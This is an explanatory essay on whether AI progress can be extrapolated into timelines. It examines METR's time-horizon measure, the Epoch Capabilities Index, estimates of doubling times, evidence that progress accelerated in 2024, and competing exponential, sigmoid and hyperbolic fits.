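# Can AI timelines be extrapolated from present rates of progress?

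## What does extrapolating AI progress assume?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing a software engineer's job or running AI research without human help. Some forecasters poll experts, and others model the economics of research. Many use trend extrapolation. They take a quantity measured over several years, calculate how fast it has grown, and project it forward at the same rate until it reaches the level of interest.

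Extrapolation is attractive because it needs no theory of how intelligence works. But it assumes that the measure tracks the ability that matters, that the measure will keep growing at its past rate, and that the forecaster knows what level of it corresponds to the milestone. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Test scores could keep rising at the same rate while models remain bad at real jobs. Scores could also be a good guide to useful work but start rising more slowly, or the forecaster could choose the wrong score as the milestone.

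Much of the doubt about any extrapolated date is about whether the rate of progress will hold. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended their trend to estimate when AI could do month-long software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide. But they said the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend applies to real work and whether it will change.

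### The time horizon

That paper introduced the measure behind much of the current argument. It came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with scores on the old one. To get around this, METR graded every task, easy or hard, by how long it takes a skilled human.

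METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate.

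Next, an AI agent, meaning a model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results, attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results, giving the probability of success for a task of any length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

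Plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date shows a trend that can be extrapolated. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker of the results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about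 a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon may not track useful work closely, because the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The human testers also start without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the horizon depends heavily on which humans are timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, biased sample of testers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

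That goes too far, but the gap he points to is real. METR revised its suite in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations. On the longer tasks, the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached a horizon of about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That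 loosely corresponds to a 50% horizon of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's suite.

Whether this gap stays constant matters more to a forecast than how large it is. Suppose AI's time horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on test tasks. Real-world progress then follows the measured trend about 3.3 doublings later, which is a delay of 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If the gap is growing, real-world progress is slower than the measured rate, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

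The evidence on this is mixed. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale and found that progress was about as fast on the messier ones. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that none of these tasks scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend, but data like this could settle the matter if companies keep publishing it.

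### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The index gives each model a single score and draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which borrows from the statistics used to compare school pupils who sat different exam papers.

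An average of scores would not work, because no model has taken every test and 60% on a hard benchmark means more than 60% on an easy one. Instead the method estimates three kinds of number at once: a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a slope α for how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

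with the same logistic function as before. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Overlaps hold the scale together. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C another, then A and C get places on one scale even though they never sat the same paper.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The same ten-point gain can therefore look modest or large depending on the benchmark, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from any single one.

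The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale also assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The researchers chose a single number mainly for simplicity, and then found that it predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks.

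It isn't obvious which ECI score a forecast should extrapolate to. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and nobody can say offhand what a model scoring 180 could do, whereas time horizons are at least measured in hours.

Both measures describe the outputs of AI development, but whether the trends last depends partly on two inputs, training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers raise it by buying more chips, using better ones, or running them longer. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. If a new training method gets the same result from half the operations, a developer who adopts it and also doubles training compute gets the same effect as quadrupling compute under the old method. The calculation of a horizon or an ECI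 score uses neither input. Extrapolating either measure therefore assumes that whatever raised it in the past will keep raising it at the same rate, without identifying what that was.

### Shapes of growth

Progress at "the same rate" can mean linear growth, where a quantity gains the same amount in each period (1, 2, 3, 4 hours), or exponential growth, where it multiplies by the same factor in each period (1, 2, 4, 8 hours). Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so that one number describes the whole curve.

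Exponential growth is hard to judge by eye on an ordinary chart because it looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16, so a quantity that doubles every four months climbs one step every four months and forms a straight line. A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every d months is h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/d, which is a line with slope 1/d.

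Superexponential growth has a shrinking doubling time, so it bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. No real quantity does that, but the example shows how much an extrapolation depends on the doubling time staying constant. A sigmoid, by contrast, is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exactly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

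The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. The capability scores of leading models have risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues used before Epoch rescaled it. Ho and colleagues also found that these scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Adding a fixed amount of capability therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, and a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every four to five months.

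### From a rate to a date

Take Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the starting point. For the milestone take 167 hours, a month of full-time human work, which Kwa and colleagues chose partly because new employees start to earn their keep after about that long. (Whether it is the right milestone is a separate problem.) If the doubling time is constant, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(milestone ÷ starting horizon)

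The milestone is 13.9 times the starting horizon, or about 3.8 doublings away. How long those take depends on which rate the forecaster extends. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole record since 2019, while press accounts of the chart usually give four months. The table applies all three doubling times to the work-month and to a work-year of about 2,000 hours.

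| Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours to a work-month | Wait from 12 hours to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 196 days | 24 months | 48 months |

The rows differ only in the rate, yet the longest wait is more than twice the shortest. Counting from February 2026, the work-month arrives in early 2027 at the fastest rate and early 2028 at the slowest. For the work-year, the gap between those dates is more than two years.

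The starting point is uncertain too. Lee gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left little to set an upper bound. At four months per doubling, reaching a work-month would take 20 months from 5 hours but only 5 months from 66 hours. That spread is wider than the one the choice of rate produces in this example. But a wrong rate causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast reaches, while a wrong starting point shifts every later date by the same number of months. Better measurement of today's models also corrects the starting point but doesn't settle the future rate. Faisal reports a work week for the newest models. If that is taken as 40 hours, a work-month is only about two doublings away, which would take 6 months at the fastest of the three rates and 13 at the slowest.

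## Has the rate of progress been constant so far?

The three doubling times in the table above (89 days, four months and 196 days) are for the same measure. They differ mostly because they cover different periods, and growth has been faster in the more recent ones. If the rate had been constant, the starting year would make little difference.

### METR's doubling times

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster growth, enough to reach an 8-hour horizon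 by that summer. He concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

METR then enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times on both suites, some with confidence intervals:

| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
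| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 2019 figure for the new suite reuses their old scores.

On either suite, growth since 2024 is about twice as fast as the long-run average. The periods overlap, so each row of the table mixes older growth with newer. Comparing individual models avoids this overlap. On the new suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are crude, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but like the table, they show that growth has sped up.

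Some of the speed-up comes from the tasks and not the models. When METR changed task suites, its estimate of the original GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Those revisions shorten the doubling time between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Any forecast that extends the 89-day rate therefore depends in part on METR's choice of tasks. The old suite also shows an acceleration, so the choice of tasks can't account for all of it.

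By early 2026 METR was also running out of tasks that the best models could not do. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. In February Claude Opus 4.6 got the very wide interval described earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's 50% horizon would be around 40 hours, based on its scores on Anthropic's own capability index. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, so from then on the suite could show that a model's 50% horizon was long but could not measure its length.

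The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stayed within the measurable range for longer. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected it to be about 6 hours for Mythos. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, METR's chart showed 4 hours, which is less than Todd expected but four times the hour he gives for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's revised task suite of November 2026 again extended the range of time horizons it could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, had a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week. Going by these figures, the horizon doubled every four months. But the figures come from different suites, and the previous change of suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, so some of the increase may come from the change of suite.

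### The Epoch index and its break in 2024

The best score on the ECI also began to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its growth rate rose by 90% in April, and that the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Statisticians call the date of a lasting change in a trend's rate a structural break.

Epoch AI has also divided the record by type of model. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, first came out in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Epoch reports that the best ECI score has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, 2.3 times the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The comparison by date gave a ratio of 1.9, but its baseline was the best models of any kind before April 2024, not just non-reasoning models.

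Nobody had released a reasoning model by April 2024, the estimated date of the change. Reasoning models could still have caused it if they brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a steeper slope. Because the two fitted lines must join, such a jump can make the estimated date too early. If the jump was J points, the line rising 14 points a year, extended backwards, meets the line rising 6 points a year J/8 years before the jump. A jump of 3.3 points would therefore put the estimated date five months early, in April. Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models arrived.

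Naam cites a rule of thumb for comparing the two measures. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, which is close to the later readings of METR's chart. At 6 points a year, each doubling would take ten months.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch ran a more formal test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures:

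- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index that it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

Epoch built the last two in much the same way as the ECI, but from results on individual questions. On all four, steady progress makes a straight line. Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time in years:

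| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each type of model, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
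| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

METR's measure is a logarithm, so all the curves with a steadily rising rate imply superexponential growth in the underlying quantity, and the exponential curve implies growth that is an exponential of an exponential.

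A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizon, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. These dates left at least four or five points for each curve.

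Epoch measured the prediction error on the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance. This matters because a researcher who chooses afterwards can usually find a measure that favours a preferred curve.

A burst of releases can look like faster progress even when scores rise no faster. Epoch therefore analyzed four versions of the data: only models that set a new record; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and daily values on straight lines drawn between records. It also removed single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would then fit best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

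Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no change in the rate of progress, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

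The three positive results are less independent than they look. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, and it correlates closely with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch warns that all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

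The winning curve could also be drawn only in hindsight. There were no reasoning models in June 2024, so a forecaster could not have drawn a second line for them. The split is good evidence that the rate changed, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Around the same time, developers were letting models use more computation per answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, and Epoch uses "reasoning" as a label for all of these changes together.

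### Task lengths on real work

All these measures use test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares them with the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI agents. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The corresponding benchmark figures are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

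Naam derives those benchmark figures, about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, from ECI scores rather than METR measurements. The 4 hours that METR did measure for Mythos is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Human time may also be measured differently for the two kinds of task, since METR's testers are new to the material. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own staff, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found would alone reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the problem and puts the effect at up to tenfold.

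Testing Naam's claim that the gap is widening requires data from more than one period, and Google has published data for only one. OpenAI has data for several months, which show its agents' success rate rising between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones.

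We can roughly estimate the horizon from these rates by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through the two rates for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on just two points, and 80% is far outside the range they cover. Still, the same data can support a rate of progress close to METR's at one success level and near-stagnation at another.

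The 80% horizon barely grew in OpenAI's data because success came to depend less on the length of the task. Agents got much better at long tasks, but many short ones presumably still fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or a broken tool. An agent that fails one in five tasks for such reasons has almost no 80% horizon, however long it can work. METR's suite has few tasks with these problems, so it could show rapid growth in the 80% horizon.

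Another weakness of OpenAI's series is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The company warned that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a team delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from half of its tasks to 70%, its overall success rate would rise from 52% to 63% with the same model. Changes in delegation can also make the improvement look smaller than it is, if researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents. Agent working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, so the mix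 of tasks very likely changed too.

Naam is right that METR's chart is a poor guide to what agents reliably do inside these companies, and he may be right that reliability on real work is growing more slowly. But OpenAI's record starts only in January 2026, so it can't show whether real-world progress sped up in 2024, as progress on the benchmarks did, or how fast it normally goes.

### A second change in 2026?

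OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also measures progress, but only in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a large body of text. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict the next token (a word or part of one) in material held back from training, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced new mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

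Perplexity improved at almost the opposite times from the benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they came almost three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced during the period when the ECI sped up. Scores then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI describes a "steep acceleration in 2026" and attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

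The flat stretch may be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a switch to longer ones would hide some improvement. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, but there are other reasons for doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord distrusts the shape of the whole curve, and OpenAI concedes that it held back little data. The measure also leaves out reasoning, the source of most of the measured gains since 2024. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, improvements in log-perplexity will shrink even if ability keeps growing.

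If pretraining sped up in 2026, benchmark scores should eventually rise faster too. So far there is only slight evidence of this at OpenAI. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version than on the original, so the 17% difference could easily come from the change of index.

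The signs of acceleration are stronger at Anthropic. Todd found that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on the company's own index. But an outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale gave Mythos about 161, almost exactly the score expected from a rise of 14 points a year since o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the ECI, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the best score across all companies. Todd also thought that the jump might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute, which would be hard to repeat. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models, and estimated that progress there is about twice as fast as before, with an interval of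 roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Growth in total AI revenue can mislead, because it can accelerate even if no company is growing faster than before. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

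The clearest change in the rate of progress in the public record came in 2024. Epoch's estimates date it between April and October and range in size from 40% faster growth in METR's time horizon to a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The change appears on measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML V2. The case for another change in 2026 is weaker because it depends mainly on internal figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the best public ECI scores have stayed close to the trend they have followed since September 2024.

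## Can the data tell a steady exponential from a curve that bends?

Two straight lines that meet in 2024 can describe the record, but a curve that has been accelerating gently for years would look much the same, and so would one that is about to level off. Epoch AI tested eight curves and could not rule out several accelerating ones. The choice matters a great deal to a forecaster because these curves are similar over the period covered by the data but diverge soon after it.

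### Why the early parts look alike

A sigmoid with a ceiling L has the formula

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is nearly the ordinary exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). The sigmoid is 11% below that exponential three doublings before the inflection point, 20% below it two doublings before, 33% one doubling before, and 50% at the inflection point.

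METR (2026) puts the error bars on its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. So even at its inflection point, a sigmoid differs from the exponential by no more than the possible error in a single measurement. Several measurements together are more precise, and comparisons between models are somewhat tighter because the models attempt the same tasks. But only a handful of models set a new record each year. When Claude Opus 4.6 landed above the earlier trend, METR's David Rein emphasized that the measurement is "extremely noisy", in a comment that Lee quotes.

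An upward bend is just as hard to see. Suppose one horizon doubles three times a year, while another starts at 2.5 doublings a year and speeds up steadily to 3.5 over two years. Both double six times in those two years, and they never differ by more than 16%. If both trends continue, the accelerating horizon is 1.7 times as long as the other at the end of year three, which is still within the error bars, and 13 times as long at the end of year five.

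### Four trends, one set of data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this using METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The post uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and updates it with the data. The statistical model is much like the one behind the ECI, but applied to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

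METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis lets difficulty vary among them, and the variation was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The author then fitted four different trends to ability over time, and all four fitted about equally well. For each trend, the table gives the average date, with a 95% interval, when the 50% horizon reaches one month and when it reaches 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder.

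| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Can bend either way | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

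The month here seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. If it were a work-month of 167 hours, the linear trend, which doubles every 4.3 months, would put the horizon of December 2025 models at under an hour, but METR measured about six hours for GPT-5.2.

The power law could have described growth slower than exponential, but the data ruled that out. Yet the saturating curve, which levels off below a month, fitted about as well as the rest. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date. In practice, the choice of curve depends on the forecaster's prior. The author points out that the intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

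### A sigmoid with its inflection point in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress may soon level off. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had put it far in the future.

They also fitted a second model, which splits ability into two components:

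horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

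Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative, not a refutation of exponential growth. They warned that they had judged every curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that their curves had more parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

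Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself and then scored both curves on the horizon itself. They concede that this isn't a fair comparison. Using the horizon itself also makes the early models nearly irrelevant, so the sigmoid is effectively fitted to the last few points. A prediction 100 times too high for GPT-2's two-second horizon is off by about three minutes, while a prediction 5% off for a three-hour horizon is off by nine minutes.

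A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling this one implied. METR's figures for the leading models around June 2025, as tdko reported them on LessWrong, were 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling at about three hours. By January 2026, before the paper came out, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

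Results from later models rule out the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The new task suite accounts for some of the gap between the ceiling and this estimate, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to 4.7 hours, still below the bottom of the interval.

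The two-component forecast allowed for more growth. A seven-month doubling time takes GPT-5's original 138 minutes to about 7 hours by July 2026. Reasoning was then just past its inflection point and could at most double that, so if base ability had little growth left, the plateau should be no higher than about 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in September is nearly three times that, so both ceilings were too low, but growth could still level off at a higher one.

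Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and finally flattens. Every sigmoid in the theorem grows from the beginning, so the overall growth rate can only fall as they level off one after another. Measured progress instead sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that speed-up because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning models, but it has no term for techniques that haven't been invented yet.

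### The hyperbola

Others have argued for a bend in the opposite direction. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a LessWrong post written after METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, proposed the curve

h = A / (t_c − t)^q

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. Its author reported that even the simplest version, with q = 1, had a third of the exponential's mean squared error. Higher values of q fitted better and moved the date later. The post gives 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, the highest value the author thought reasonable.

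The commenter gjm found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both curves' errors on the horizons. Ge and colleagues' comparison had the same mismatch, but here it favoured a curve that shoots upward. When gjm fitted both curves the same way, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author accepted the correction. All three dates have since passed without an infinite horizon.

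METR uses the same 50% success threshold for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By the paper's estimate, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

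This horizon has to become infinite if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, so a steep final rise isn't absurd. The dispute is over when that rise begins. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's defender cites a statistical score that favours a hyperbola even after a penalty for extra parameters. A critic expects exponential growth until the last few doublings. The two views predict nearly the same data until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite.

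The measure is also very sensitive to error. It depends on where the curve for AI success crosses the curve for human success, and if their slopes are similar, a slight change in either curve can move the crossing far. The defender concedes that the human data may not be good enough for an accurate prediction.

### Which errors can bend a trend?

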